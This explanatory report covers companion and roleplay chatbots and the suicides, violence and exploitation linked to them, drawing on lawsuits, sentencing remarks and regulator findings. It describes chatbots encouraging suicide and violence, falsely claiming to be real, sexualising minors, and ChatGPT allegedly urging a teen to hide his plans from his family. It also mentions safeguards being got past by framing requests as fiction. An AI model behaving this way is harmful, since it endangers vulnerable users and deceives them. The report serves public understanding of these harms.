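# Serious harms from AI companion and entertainment chatbots

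## What companion and roleplay chatbots are and why they were rated low risk

Companion chatbots are chatbots that companies design or market to give friendship, romance or emotional support over many conversations. Roleplay chatbots play fictional or real characters that users choose or write, and companies usually sell them as entertainment. Both run on large language models, the technology behind general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which some people also use for company. Families, doctors and public authorities have linked these products to suicides, violence, sexual exploitation of minors and worsening delusions. Even so, the law has mostly treated them lightly. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found that very few countries had proposed legislation on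 AI companions and that the EU had no specific framework for them.

Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka released in November 2017, is the oldest of the well-known companions. The free version offers a "friend", and paying users can choose a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. The company counted 10 million users in January 2023 and more than 40 million in 2025. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, lets users write characters, many of them taken from films, games or real life, and publish them for others to talk to. In a January 2026 complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General put its monthly users at over 20 million. Chai, also from 2021, shows people a feed of user-made characters to swipe through and reports more than 1.4 million daily users. Nomi, which sells customised companions, comes from Glimpse.AI, a much smaller company with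 seven staff. Meta has put AI characters inside Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, so people can come across one without looking for a companion app.

Replika's figure includes everyone who ever signed up, while Chai's covers only daily users. For children, the best figures come from Australia, where the online safety regulator surveyed a representative sample of 1,950 people aged 10 to 17 in 2026. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, 8% had ever used an AI companion, including 5% who had used Character.AI, 1% Chai and 0.3% Nomi. In the United States, Character.AI holds more than 21 million accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The true share of minors is probably higher than one in ten,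 because for years a child could enter an earlier birth date.

Character.AI is now selling those accounts. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The platform will continue under a new owner if the court approves the sale. The buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18 users, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

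### How a companion chatbot works

These chatbots are built on language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, then trained further to hold a conversation. Companion companies often use models developed by others. In October 2025 eSafety used its legal powers to make Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI describe their systems. Two thirds of the models behind Nomi were unmodified commercial ones. About a third of Character.AI's models were its own, and outside companies or volunteers had fine-tuned the rest, training existing models further on smaller, specialised sets of text. eSafety points out that a company using an outside model may not know what went into it.

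The model plays a persona, a character with a name, a manner and a relation to the user. In its simplest form, a persona is a page of text that the software places before the conversation and resends to the model with every new message, as part of the "system prompt". On Character.AI, the persona's writer describes the character from the character's point of view, drafts a greeting and can add sample conversations. Nomi's users fill in a backstory, inclinations, appearance, preferences and boundaries. The same text can include safety rules. Nomi told eSafety that it had added a hidden instruction to every companion's "Boundaries" section to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. The model therefore receives a safety rule in the same way as a description of a possessive boyfriend, as text that it has to reconcile with the rest.

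Memory makes the character seem to know the user. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the product stores the conversation and sends the recent part back each time. Many products also save notes from older chats (a sister's name, a bad week at work) and add them to the model's input when they seem relevant. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) uses this continuity to distinguish a companion, which has a lasting character and a continuing relationship with the user, from an assistant, whose session closes after it answers a question. People talk with a character on Character.AI for weeks or months while the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Memory also creates a risk, because if a user and a character have spent a month building up a belief that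 the neighbours are spies, that month is part of the material the model uses to write its next reply.

Finally, companies train the model on what users do. Character.AI users can rate a reply from one to four stars, and the ratings mainly affect that character but also, to some degree, the whole system. Chai also trains on user feedback, and it has run contests that award outside developers cash based on how well their models hold people's attention. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all told eSafety that they fine-tuned on chat histories, both the individual user's and all users' combined. All three said they used automatic filters at this stage to catch child abuse and self-harm material, and Character.AI and Chai said they also filtered for pornography.

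Engagement optimisation means training or designing a product so that people talk to it longer or return more often. Companies have an obvious reason to want this, and signals such as star ratings and return visits are easy to collect. But a star rating only measures whether a reply pleased someone at that moment, and neither signal measures whether the conversation left the person better off.

### Why people slide from one use to another

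The three product types differ in what the company sells, but the way a person uses any of them can change within an hour. For example, a teenager playing out an adventure with a knight might mention a quarrel at home and spend the rest of the evening being comforted by the knight. The screen and the model stay the same, nothing marks the moment when the game becomes a source of emotional support, and the teenager may well not notice the change.

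Some companies deliberately left the purpose of their chatbots open. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, writes that Character.AI's founders spoke openly of letting users work out their own uses for the service, and that many users took characters as friends, therapists and confidants. The Illinois Attorney General's office says people confided their innermost thoughts to characters that included "therapist" and "physician" characters. Kentucky's complaint quotes the company's marketing line "Characters are good at pretending to be real", which may weaken the effect of a disclaimer that everything is made up.

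General-purpose assistants are also used for companionship and roleplay, and they have far more users than companion apps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users at the start of 2026. That number has since grown. Assistants can now also keep memories between sessions and take on a chosen personality, so the features that once set companions apart no longer clearly distinguish them. When eSafety published its findings, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said the lines between homework helpers and companions were beginning to blur.

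The Australian survey gives an idea of how common this is. Of the children surveyed, 79% had used an assistant or a companion, and 54% of those had done so for what the regulator calls companion-type purposes. That is about 43% of all the children, but only 8% had ever opened a companion app, so at least four in five of the children with companion-type uses had only ever used an assistant. The category is broad and includes advice about physical health. Counting only those who chatted about feelings or challenges in their lives, the share is about 17% of all the children, still about twice the share who had tried a companion.

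### The case for a low rating

A risk tier is a category in a law or policy that sets how strict a product's duties are according to its presumed danger. The EU AI Act is the best-known law built this way, and people usually describe it as having four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of harmful manipulation.
- **High risk:** providers of AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, or that has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, must meet duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.
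- **Limited risk:** providers of systems such as chatbots must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk:** everything else, from spam filters to most video games, carries almost no duties under the Act.

Annex III groups its uses into eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services such as credit. Classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider declares. A chatbot declared to be for company or entertainment seems at first to belong in the lower risk tiers, though determining its exact legal position takes some analysis.

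The low-risk rating has some logic to it. Companion chatbots don't reject job applicants, refuse loans or prescribe treatment, so a law meant to protect people from decisions they cannot escape has good reason to focus on other systems first. A conversation causes harm through what the user then believes or does, which makes responsibility harder to assign, but the harm can still be serious.

The content is also fiction, or is labelled as fiction. Novels and horror games are full of cruelty and despair, and they are sold without risk assessments. Chai made roughly this argument when eSafety asked about sentiment analysis, software that detects when a conversation turns emotionally negative. The company said it deliberately didn't use sentiment analysis, calling it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling", and instead used classifiers to judge what the user was trying to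 achieve. The argument has some merit, since software that flagged every expression of grief would ruin most stories. But the fiction label covers only what the character says. A user's message about wanting to die can look the same whether the user is playing a role or in danger, and the company has to guess which.

Another argument for rating these chatbots low risk is that people choose to use them. Nobody has to download Replika, adults can spend their evenings as they like, and many users enjoy the company. Among the Australian children who had used an assistant or a companion, 85% said it had at some point made them feel something positive, and 47% said it had made them feel something negative. Of the three arguments, this is the strongest for most users but the weakest for those who find it hard to stop. Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way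 that displaces other people or is hard to stop. Being fond of a character is not enough to qualify. People who have become reliant did choose the product at first, but being able to close the app no longer protects them much.

Because companies had few binding duties, protection depended heavily on what each one thought necessary. In its findings for July to September 2025, eSafety reported that none of the four services had robust age checks. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety, and Character.AI had 37 people, some of them contractors, for its millions of users. The regulator found that only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, although Chai said it switched such chats to a separate model that offered "resources and de-escalation". Since then, Character.AI has removed open-ended chat for under-18s, and Chub AI has withdrawn from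 Australia.

### Who is vulnerable, and to what

A vulnerable user is a person at raised risk of harm because of age, mental illness, cognitive decline, isolation or an acute crisis. Children are the clearest case because, as Negreiro and Anaç explain, they are still developing cognitively and emotionally. Other kinds of vulnerability are harder to see and may be temporary. Someone who signed up for fun can have a breakdown months later while still using the same character. Isolation is a particular difficulty for this market because a product sold as a remedy for loneliness will tend to attract lonely people.

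The most serious harms are suicide and self-harm, followed by violence against others. Sexual exploitation of minors includes sexual conversations with children and the use of chatbots to produce abuse material. Chatbots may also reinforce delusions or encourage disordered eating, and emotional reliance can be a harm in itself. Companies' own counts give only a rough sense of scale, because a small service, or one whose users rarely complain, would have a low count even if its characters often wrote harmful things. In the three months that eSafety examined, Character.AI confirmed 1,527 user reports worldwide about child sexual exploitation and 642 about self-harm, while Nomi confirmed two of each.

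### What each kind of evidence can answer

Court and police files often contain the messages, so they are the best source for what a chatbot wrote to a particular person before that person came to harm. They are a poor guide to how often such harm occurs, and a plaintiff's claim about the cause is an allegation until a court has tested it. Clinical records add a diagnosis and the course of an illness, but they also cover one patient at a time.

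Measuring how often harms occur requires larger samples. Researchers who obtain collections of real conversations can count how often a pattern appears, at least among the people whose chats they have. They can use surveys and interviews to learn how many people use chatbots for company and how it feels, but a single survey cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people seek out chatbots. Randomised trials can separate the two because chance decides who gets which chatbot, but they tend to be short, and suicide is far too rare for them to detect. When a company suddenly changes or withdraws a character, researchers can also study the effects on people who were already attached to it, which ethics boards would not allow them to do as an experiment.

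Other studies examine the chatbots themselves. Some testers pose as a distressed teenager or a person with delusions to see what a product writes in a known situation, without putting a real user at risk. Other researchers change one thing about a model, such as its training signal or the persona it plays, to investigate why it responds to such users as it does.

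## Court and police records of harm from companion products

Most of what the public knows about people coming to harm while using companion or roleplay chatbots comes from a few cases in Belgium, England and the United States. Only the English case led to a judge's findings about what happened. The others are known through lawsuits that settled before trial and chat logs that users or their families gave to journalists.

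### Early cases on Chai and Replika

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, a health researcher with two young children, whom it called Pierre. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and had spent six weeks confiding in "Eliza", a chatbot character on the Chai app. His widow found the conversations and showed them to the paper. Eliza wrote "I feel that you love me more than her", meaning his wife, and that they would live together in paradise. Pierre came to believe that he could give up his life in exchange for AI saving the planet, and Eliza's replies encouraged the idea. In one message, Eliza asked why he hadn't killed himself sooner if he wanted to die.

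His widow believes he would still be alive without the chatbot, but no court examined the case. Chai acknowledged the death and began showing a supportive message under conversations about suicide. After this change, Vice's reporters could still get the app to discuss methods of suicide. A co-founder told Vice that it would be wrong to blame the outside language model the app ran on, because Chai itself had made it "more emotional, fun and engaging".

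On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. About three weeks earlier he had created a Replika companion called Sarai, and they exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual. Mr Justice Hilliard described the exchanges in his sentencing remarks of October 2023. When Chail wrote that he was an assassin, Sarai replied that it was impressed. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "that's very wise", and it later told him that he could do it even at Windsor.

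Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, making threats to kill and carrying an offensive weapon. The judge concluded that Chail had become psychotic and sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a high-security psychiatric hospital. Luka, Replika's maker, did not respond to the BBC's request for comment.

The sentencing remarks were the most carefully tested of these records, and in them the chatbot is one influence among several. Hilliard found that Chail's homicidal thoughts came before his psychosis. Chail wanted revenge for a massacre by British troops at Amritsar in 1919, and earlier in 2021 he had applied for posts that might have brought him near the royal family. So he already had the plan that Sarai repeatedly approved of in the weeks before he acted on it.

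### Two teenagers on Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, brought the first wrongful death suit against Character.AI, also naming its two founders and Google. According to her allegations, as described in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), his parents saw his mental health decline sharply within a month or two of his starting to use the app. He kept to his bedroom, had trouble at school and received a new diagnosis of anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. He was most attached to "Dany", a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a single day without her, and that when they were apart they both "get really depressed and go crazy".

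Garcia alleges that the characters had highly sexual conversations with her son, that one urged him to be loyal only to it, and that one echoed his suicidal thoughts. In his last exchange with the character Dany, he said that he was coming home, and it replied, "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". He died moments later. Neither message mentions death, so a filter for talk of suicide would probably have let both through. They were alarming only because of his earlier messages, which the company had stored.

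Character.AI said it was heartbroken by the death and announced a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide prevention line. It also disputed part of the record. Users can edit a character's replies, and the company's head of trust and safety told CBS News that Setzer had done so, writing the most sexually graphic replies himself.

Juliana Peralta, who was 13 and lived in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her parents sued in September 2025. She confided mostly in "Hero", a character from the video game *Omori*, and Kentucky's complaint repeats her parents' allegation that other characters had sexual conversations with her, some of which were violent. She withdrew from friends and family. In October 2023 she told Hero that she was going to write her suicide letter. When police opened her phone after her death, the app was showing a "romantic" conversation.

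*60 Minutes* counted 55 times that Juliana mentioned her intention to kill herself. The app never alerted her parents or got her help in any other way. Some of Hero's messages did discourage her. In one exchange, which the Washington Post published when the family sued, they pleaded with her to stop thinking of suicide as a solution and promised that she and Hero would work through it together. A friend her age might well have written the same, but could also have told an adult. Character.AI declined an interview with *60 Minutes* and said that it had "always prioritized safety for all users".

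### Cases on Nomi and Meta that stayed out of court

Al Nowatzki, a Minnesota man, read his chatbot conversations aloud on a podcast. In early 2025, after talking to a Nomi companion called Erin for about five months, he steered their story towards her death and his wish to join her. Erin told him to kill himself and gave him instructions. Nowatzki, who was never in danger, then made a second companion, kept the default settings, and got similar encouragement, some of it in messages the app sent unprompted. He gave the screenshots to Eileen Guo, who reported them in MIT Technology Review.

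When Nowatzki contacted Glimpse.AI, the company behind Nomi, a representative said it did not want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". The company later told Guo that simply blocking words or refusing sensitive conversations would also cause harm, and suggested that Nowatzki had been trying to trick the model. Both points have some merit. A companion that stopped responding at the word "suicide" would fail people who needed to talk, and Nowatzki had steered the story in that direction. But a person in despair might steer it the same way and be serious about suicide. Later that year, the company told Australia's regulator that Nomi had a hidden instruction to reject encouragement of self-harm, which suggests that the company came to see some need for a fixed limit.

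Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, was impaired after a stroke and had recently become confused enough to get lost near his home. In March 2025 he began exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character created by Meta. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was real, flirted with him, and invited him to an address in New York. His family could not talk him out of going. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

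His family gave the transcript to Reuters, whose reporter Jeff Horwitz published the story that August. The correspondence was only about a thousand words long, and Wongbandue never asked for a romance. A notice in the chat said that the messages were generated by AI, but Billie's messages contradicted it. Meta declined to comment on the death. Horwitz had also obtained Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which did not restrict them from telling users they were real people and allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them.

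### Character.AI from the first suit to Kentucky's complaint

Garcia's suit gave an American court its first chance to decide how the law should classify a companion chatbot. Character.AI moved to dismiss the case, arguing that its characters' output was speech that users had a First Amendment right to receive. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in claims about its design, but not in claims about the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, a court can hold a company liable for leaving out age checks, for example, without deciding whether any particular sentence was unlawful. Because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, Conway made no finding on why Setzer died.

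Other families also sued after Garcia. A suit filed in Texas in December 2024 included allegations of self-harm, and families filed three more, including the Peraltas', in Colorado and New York in September 2025. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes a company statement that called the steps "more conservative than our peers". Minors could still use other features, including Stories, in which they choose characters and a scenario. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that these stories can be explicit and that children could still reach open-ended chat by giving a false birth date.

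In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's suit, along with other families' cases, without publishing the terms. The settlement ended a case that might have produced a trial verdict or an appeal ruling on free speech.

Kentucky sued on 8 January, and a settlement with a family does not bind a state. Its complaint is broader than the families' suits. The state accuses the company and both founders of selling an "inherently dangerous" technology to consumers, and relies heavily on what the founders knew. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model that Google held back from the public over safety concerns. In a 2023 interview, one of them, Noam Shazeer, said the new company aimed to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". Kentucky also tries to pre-empt a defence under Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for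 what their users post. It argues that the characters' replies are the company's own content because the company's model generated them.

Kentucky originally blacked out the most serious passages of its filing, including what it said multiple chatbots had "encouraged users to" do. On 7 October 2026 the state filed an unredacted version, which Horwitz (2026) described for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. In one chat, which Kentucky dates to 2025, a character called a user who was unhappy with their appearance "ugly as hell" and recommended a dangerous way of losing weight. In another, a character encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm, writing that it "can help you feel more alive". The filing also includes a March 2025 email in which a user reported that a character had turned aggressive, called them "just a kid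 who have mental illness" and told them to kill themselves.

Horwitz points out that the circumstances behind these chats are unclear. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children but does not give everyone's age. A character insulting a distressed child unprompted would be a serious product failure. The same words would mean something different if an adult had written the character as a bully, or if a tester had spent an hour trying to provoke it, though it would still matter that the company's filters let them through. The email is weaker evidence than the transcripts because it is a user's report of a conversation. Character.AI did not immediately comment. Google said it had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

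### The bankruptcy and the states' conditions

Character Technologies, the parent company of Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after the unredacted filing. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Investors had valued Character Technologies at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). When it filed, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company cited high costs and potential liabilities from lawsuits, so the harm cases were probably only part of its financial trouble.

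Two days later the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the bankruptcy court a 28-page notice. The states wanted any buyer to know what they would expect, and they reserved the right to oppose a sale, though the notice was not a lawsuit or a formal objection. They had been investigating since Garcia's suit and had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before it went bankrupt. Only Kentucky's attorney general had sued, although Pennsylvania's medical board had taken action in May over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor.

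Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, counts nine conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog post on the filing, gives the fullest list of what the states want from a buyer:

- age checks that do not rely only on the birth date a user enters
- limits on minors' open-ended chats
- removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
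- safeguards for users in crisis
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human
- a privacy programme
- a chance for all users to delete their data before any sale
- no training of models on chats beyond what users and parents agreed to
- advertising opt-outs that work across a person's devices

Most of the first five respond to something in the families' cases. They also show that the company's own reforms had left much unresolved. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the limits on minors as voluntary and incomplete, and warns that a future owner could reverse them. The company had also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). After such a sale, people with older claims normally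 have to seek payment from what is left of the bankrupt company rather than from the buyer.

The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the agreement did not require the bidder to keep the existing privacy protections. Character.AI at first asked the court to keep the bidder's backer confidential, then disclosed that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, and this time they objected, asking the court to reject the terms or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale.

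According to the states, characters drew children and adults into explicit sexual exchanges in some of those conversations, and in others users discussed self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" characters. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, adds that the data includes the risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. How well those scores worked, and how the company responded to high ones, would be important evidence in any future case.

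Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a package that the company valued at more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney separately won a licence to some of the technology, but not the app or the chats, for $20 million. As of 5 December the court had not approved either deal. It will consider both on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

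In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denied that the deal was a sale of user data to a data buyer. It said that the chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the buyer is committed to its safety standards. Leaving out the under-18 accounts partly meets the states' objection, but the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors. In their October notice, the states argued that it had probably classified a lot of children's data as adult data.

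### What recurs in the chatbots' replies

The products, models and users in these cases differ a good deal, but the most consistent similarity in the replies is that the chatbot stayed in character during a crisis. Sarai answered a plan to kill the Queen as an admiring girlfriend would, and Erin treated suicide as the next turn in a ghost story. Hero's reply was kinder, but it kept Juliana inside the fiction, where the only help available came from Hero. Because the persona shapes every reply, the character reacts to a user's despair as one more event in the story. A warm character may comfort the user and a reckless one may encourage the harm, but neither will stop the story and direct them to a real person unless the company has made it do so.

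Chatbots' claims to be real did the clearest damage in the case of Wongbandue, who set out for New York to meet a woman who did not exist. Kentucky alleges that characters on Character.AI insisted they were real, contradicting the app's own disclaimers. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that in testing by consumer groups, which the states cite, a "therapist" character promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". The Belgian case shows the limits of fixing this with a label. A notice of the kind the EU AI Act requires would have given Pierre no new information, because he knew that Eliza was an AI. His plan depended on that, since he expected AI to save the planet in return.

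Conversations became sexual in both teenagers' cases and in the states' filings, though who started it is often disputed. *60 Minutes* reported that the characters had often begun the explicit conversations with Juliana, while Character.AI says Setzer wrote the most graphic lines himself. The difference matters less for a 14-year-old than for an adult, because a company that lets a child carry on a sexual story with its product has a problem whoever wrote the first line. In Wongbandue's short exchange, there is little doubt that the flirting came from Billie.

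There is less evidence that chatbots discouraged users' relationships with other people. Eliza compared itself with Pierre's wife, and Garcia alleges that a character pressed her son to be faithful to it. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) adds that characters encouraged children to hide content from their parents. But much of what families describe is a young person withdrawing, which teenagers who are becoming depressed often do without a chatbot's encouragement. Only the messages can show whether a chatbot encouraged it, and most of them are not public.

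### How far the records can be trusted

The number of official documents makes the evidence look broader than it is. Kentucky's account of Setzer and Peralta comes from the families' lawsuits and press reports about them. The 40 attorneys general then attached Kentucky's complaint to their notice, along with the Texas suit and the petition from Pennsylvania's medical board. Their signatures show that the states take the allegations seriously, but they aren't evidence that each state separately investigated what happened to a child.

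A case also becomes public only if someone unlocks the phone, finds the chats, sees a connection and tells a lawyer or a reporter. Lawyers prefer cases with a sympathetic victim, striking messages and a defendant with money, and Google's involvement made Character.AI a more attractive target than a small firm like Glimpse.AI. The six users described here are therefore no guide to the typical user, or even the typical victim. Deaths involving a chatbot are also missing from the record when nobody looked at the phone. Some of the tens of millions of users would have died by suicide even without chatbots, so a list of deaths cannot by itself show that the products raise the risk.

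Partial transcripts can mislead. Garcia's complaint highlights an exchange in which Dany dismissed a doubt her son had raised about killing himself. The New York Times printed another, in which Dany wrote "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me". Both may be accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would form a very different idea of the product from a reader who saw only the second. Each side in a lawsuit has reason to pick the messages that help it. If an app lets users edit replies, even a complete transcript may not show who wrote what without the company's server records.

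Earlier illness makes it harder still to say what the chatbot contributed, and the order of events does little to settle it. Pierre was anxious about the climate before he began using Eliza, Chail had violent thoughts before he began using Sarai, and Wongbandue had been unwell for years. Setzer was diagnosed after he began using the app, which fits his mother's account but would also fit an illness that was already developing and that drew him to Dany. The companies should still expect lonely and unwell people among their users, and the law can hold a company responsible for making an existing illness worse.

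A trial could have resolved some of this. Lawyers for the families would have obtained internal emails and full logs, and experts would have been cross-examined about the cause of death. The settlements ended that process, and they are poor evidence for either side because a company may pay to avoid publicity or legal costs as well as to avoid losing. Lawsuits over ChatGPT and Gemini may still reach a verdict. Among the cases over companion products, Kentucky's is the most likely to reach one, because bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its consumer protection laws. Even if Kentucky wins, the court might find only that Character.AI misled the public about safety, without deciding why any particular child died.

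## Lawsuits and clinical records on general assistants used as companions

Families have accused OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) of causing much the same harms as Character.AI, although neither company sells its assistant as a companion. Psychiatrists have begun to publish accounts of patients who became psychotic while using an assistant heavily.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By November he was telling it about his suicidal thoughts, and he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his phone. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025.

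The Raines allege that ChatGPT at first encouraged their son Adam to think positively but from January gave him information about suicide methods. In March he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT urged him not to, asked him to let their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him, and later helped him draft a suicide note. The exchange about the sign may be the most damaging for OpenAI, because Adam had thought of a way to get help and ChatGPT discouraged it.

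The Raines also say that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing. By contrast, a filter would probably have missed Sewell Setzer's last exchange on Character.AI. The Raines accuse OpenAI of weakening its rules before it released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, by removing a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide and by telling the model to assume that users meant well.

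In its court response that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that, by his own account in the chats, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. It also said he had found information elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and had got past ChatGPT's warnings by saying he was building a character.

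Both sides' accounts of the chat log could be accurate. A referral to a crisis line does little if the conversation returns to the suicide plan in the next message, so a court would need to see what followed each of the 100 referrals. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it less likely that ChatGPT gave him the idea, but they don't explain why it would advise him to hide a sign from his family. The invented character shows that general assistants, like fiction apps, face the problem of distinguishing a story from a real crisis.

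On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards are supposed to prevent. This weakens the defence based on the number of referrals, since early referrals are little evidence of how the model responded later. The problem particularly affects people who use an assistant as a companion, because they tend to have long conversations with it.

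### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Jupiter, Florida, talked to the voice version of Gemini, named it "Xia" and called it his wife. According to Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide*, Gemini called him "my king", and he reportedly had no documented history of mental health problems. He died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google in March 2026, in what appears to be the first wrongful death suit over Gemini.

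The suit describes about two months of conversations that developed into a spy story. Fortune (2026) reported that Gavalas came to believe Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport, and that he went to the area in tactical gear in late September. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* adds the allegation that Gemini convinced him his father was a "foreign intelligence asset". His father alleges that after the trip failed, the chatbot urged him to die so he could join his AI wife. When he wrote that he was afraid of dying, it replied that he was choosing "to arrive", according to complaint excerpts published by CBS News.

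Google responded much as OpenAI did. A spokesperson said Gemini had told Gavalas it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The company also said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm.

A reminder that Gemini was an AI would have told Gavalas nothing new, as with Pierre, the Belgian man who used Chai. Gavalas's delusion was that the AI was conscious, in love with him and held captive. To contradict this, Gemini would have had to deny all three and keep denying them when he returned to the story. Google may be able to show that it did, but so far the public has mostly seen the passages that his father's lawyers chose.

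### Alexander Taylor and "Juliet"

Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old man in Florida, had diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. His father told the New York Times that Taylor had used ChatGPT for years without trouble. In March 2025 he started writing a novel with its help, and the conversations moved on to whether AI could be conscious. He fell in love with an entity called Juliet, who he believed lived inside ChatGPT. When he asked Juliet to come out, ChatGPT replied that she could hear him.

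In April Taylor became convinced that OpenAI had killed Juliet. His father tried to reason with him, and they fought. His father called the police, then called again to warn them that his son was mentally ill. While Taylor waited for the police, he told ChatGPT that he was dying that day and asked to speak to Juliet. The chatbot offered crisis resources only after he said this. When the police arrived, he ran at them with a knife, and they shot and killed him.

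Taylor's illness began long before Juliet, so his case is weak evidence that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic. It is better evidence of what triggered the safeguards. He got a crisis message when he said he was about to die, but not during the weeks he had spent grieving for a conscious being he believed was inside the software. OpenAI told the Times that ChatGPT can feel more personal than earlier technologies, especially to vulnerable people, and that it was working to reduce the ways the chatbot might reinforce harmful behaviour.

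### The 2026 suits and rulings

Many more plaintiffs sued in 2026. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June over her daughter's suicide, and in July a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits, one of them over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no known history of mental illness. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. Some of the new cases do not involve companionship. One couple says ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

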